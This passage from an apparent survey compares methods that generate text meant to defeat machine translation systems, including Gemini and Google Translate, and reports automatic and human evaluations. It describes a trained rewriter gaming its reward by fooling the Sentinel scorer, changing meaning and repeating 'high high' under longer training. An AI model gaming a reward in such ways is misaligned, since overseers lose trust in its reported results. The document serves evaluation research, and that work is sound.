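| MT-breaker without seeds | 45.1 | 29.8 |

In the last row, the language model also writes the first version. These texts are much harder to translate, but they cover fewer topics and rarely resemble anything a person would write. Starting from real text balances difficulty and naturalness better. With such seeds, MT-breaker lowered Google's score further than picking the worst of ten invented texts did, and its texts were far more natural.

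Some changes add terms with a specialised meaning. A pilot's note about practising "stalls and slow flight" became one about "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes". In flying, an attitude is the aircraft's orientation relative to the horizon, so translating it as a state of mind is a clear error. Other changes are less useful to a tester. "Heheh not one but three!" became "Heheh not one, two, but three!!!11!oneeleven", and it is unclear what a good translation would be.

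Zouhar and colleagues also tested each set of texts on the systems it wasn't written for. With seeds, texts written to defeat one of the three language models lowered Google's score from 85.6 to about 75, and texts written against Google lowered it to 67. So a little over half of the larger fall came from text that is difficult for translators in general, and the rest from feedback on Google's own output. The texts written against Google also lowered the three language models' scores from about 89 or 90 to between 82 and 83.

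Showing the rewriting model the quality scores during the ten rounds did not help. Without seeds, it made the results worse, apparently because the model kept working on the lowest-scoring version so far, even when that version could not be made any harder to translate.

### Training a model to write difficult text

MT-breaker repeats its ten rounds for every text. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder et al., 2026) instead trains a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to produce a difficult version in one attempt. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of the same text, each version receives a reward, and training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely.

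The reward for rewriting x as y is a weighted sum:

r = r_difficulty + 0.4 · r_length + 0.8 · r_meaning + 0.5 · r_acceptability + 0.2 · r_errors

The last two terms reward grammatical English. The first is five times the fall in estimated translation quality, limited to the range from −2 to 2. The meaning term is +0.5 if a similarity score for x and y is at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise. Falling below 0.70 therefore lowers the reward by 0.8, which a further fall of 0.16 in estimated quality offsets. So the model can earn a higher reward by changing the meaning if the translation gets enough worse. The researchers had tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits.

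During training, two open translators, NLLB and Helsinki, translated the texts into Italian, and CometKiwi scored the translations. On the WMT25 texts, the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.48. With the same language model but no extra training, the score was 0.64, although the prompt also asked for text that is hard to translate. WMT24 is the better test because the training texts came from WMT25 and the model had not seen those from WMT24. On WMT24, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54. Zogaj and colleagues did not test a commercial translator.

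In one example, "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" became "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". The new version is idiomatic and hard to translate, but it describes pretending to live like ordinary people rather than selling luxury to them.

### Replacing words without any queries

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, guide their search with the gradients of Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well translators will do. They never query the target during the search. They keep about 50 versions of a text at a time. In each round they use the gradients to pick promising single-token replacements, try 64 changes to each version, and keep the best results plus a few random ones so that the versions don't become too similar.

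The simpler variant replaces only whole words. The other has a first phase that may also insert pieces of words, which leads to nonsense, and a second that replaces tokens until a language model scores the text as fluent again. "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today" and finally "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". Little more than the general shape of the original sentence remains, so the result has to be compared with its own translation, like the captions from the latent space.

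The tests used 200 texts in five languages on NLLB, TranslateGemma and Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial language model. The average xCOMET score, which also estimates quality without a reference translation, fell from 0.93 to 0.82 with the two-phase method and to 0.86 with the whole-word search. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered it to 0.88, and asking a language model to replace exactly two words lowered it to 0.86, so the whole-word search did no better than a single prompt. The two-phase method lowered the score of Gemini 3 Flash by 0.11, nearly as much as the 0.13 drop for NLLB, a much weaker model.

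### Whether people agree with the scores

A search that minimises a quality score can succeed by making the translation worse or by finding text that the scoring model scores incorrectly. The second happened when Zogaj and colleagues trained one version of their model on Sentinel's predictions. Sentinel then rated the texts as much harder, but the estimated quality of their translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

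Another problem was that training for too long produced repeated words. In the selected version, trained for 2,000 steps, the most common word pairs were ordinary ones such as "go to" and "low key". By step 3,500, "high high" occurred 1,965 times, although the quality scores had mostly continued to fall.

The size of an effect also depends on the scoring model. MT-breaker with seeds lowered the language model's estimate by an average of 22 points across its four targets, and the MetricX estimate by an average of 10. Zouhar and colleagues note that these scoring models were trained mostly on grammatical text and may be unreliable on anything else. Selecting the worst of 11 versions by the same score exaggerates the effect further, because it favours versions whose scores are too low.

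All three groups therefore also used human judges. Ten native German speakers rated texts from Zogaj and colleagues, along with their NLLB translations, on a scale from 1 to 100. Translation quality fell from 56.5 for the originals to 41.3 for the rewritten texts, even though the training had not used German. Naturalness also fell, from 67.1 to 60.0, whereas the automatic judge had given the rewritten texts higher naturalness scores on WMT25. The texts with the worst translations were not consistently the least natural, so clumsy English probably does not explain the whole drop in translation quality.

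Kalikman and colleagues got weaker results from human raters. On a scale from 1 to 5, translation quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4 with the two-phase method, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The raters saw only 25 original texts in each version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The grammaticality of the texts fell much further, from 4.0 to 2.4, although the automatic measure of fluency had hardly changed. A bad translation reveals less about the translator if the text it was given is ungrammatical.

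For MT-breaker, professional translators produced Czech and German versions of the texts designed to defeat Gemini 2.5, and professional annotators rated both these translations and Gemini's. The ratings confirmed that the texts written without seeds were the hardest. However, the human translations were rated similarly to Gemini's, and the annotators marked some of the texts written without seeds as untranslatable. A low score may therefore mean that a text is difficult for anyone, rather than that the system has a fault developers could correct. This human evaluation did not include Google Translate, so the fall in Google Translate's score from 85.6 to 67.0 was measured only automatically.

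### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table lists the main result of each method. "Output" means that the attacker reads the target's translations.

| Source | Access | Change to the text | Systems tested | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2017 | output | new caption from a latent space | Google | probing function | seven examples, no success rate |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2020 | output, gradients of a copy | 10–13% of tokens | Google, Bing, Systran | a German word becomes its opposite | 12–23% of successes on the copy transfer |
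| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | output of the attacker's own models | 20% of words | Baidu, Bing | round-trip BLEU | 41.8 to 17.3 (Baidu), 38.2 to 14.7 (Bing) |
| Sadrizadeh and colleagues, 2023 | output, gradients of another model | 15–17% of tokens | mBART50, Google | BLEU more than halved | 63–70% of sentences (mBART50) |
| *Translate your gibberish*, 2023 | output | new strings of letters | Google, DeepL, Yandex | improbable input, ordinary output | lists of strings, no success rate |
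| Zouhar and colleagues, 2025 | output | rewriting by a language model | Google, three language models | quality estimation | 85.6 to 67.0 (Google, with seeds) |
| Zogaj and colleagues, 2026 | output of open translators, in training only | rewriting by a trained language model | NLLB, Helsinki | CometKiwi | 0.74 to 0.54 (unseen texts) |
| Kalikman and colleagues, 2026 | gradients of a difficulty estimator | replaced tokens | NLLB, TranslateGemma, Gemini 3 Flash | xCOMET | 0.93 to 0.82 |

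Even the rows for Google cannot be compared with each other. The 2017 system no longer existed in 2025, and Google may have fixed the weaknesses earlier attacks used. The 22% transfer rate measures how often single words turned into their opposites, while the fall of 18.6 points is an average over whole texts and could come from a few severe errors or many small ones.

The attacks also start from different text. Zhao, Dua and Singh used captions of at most ten words, while Zouhar and colleagues used seeds that averaged 33 words and came from a contest whose organisers wanted difficult text. The tests for success differ too. BLEU against the old reference penalises any change of meaning, while quality estimation and round trips allow the source to change meaning, so an attack could do well on one test and fail another with the same sentences.
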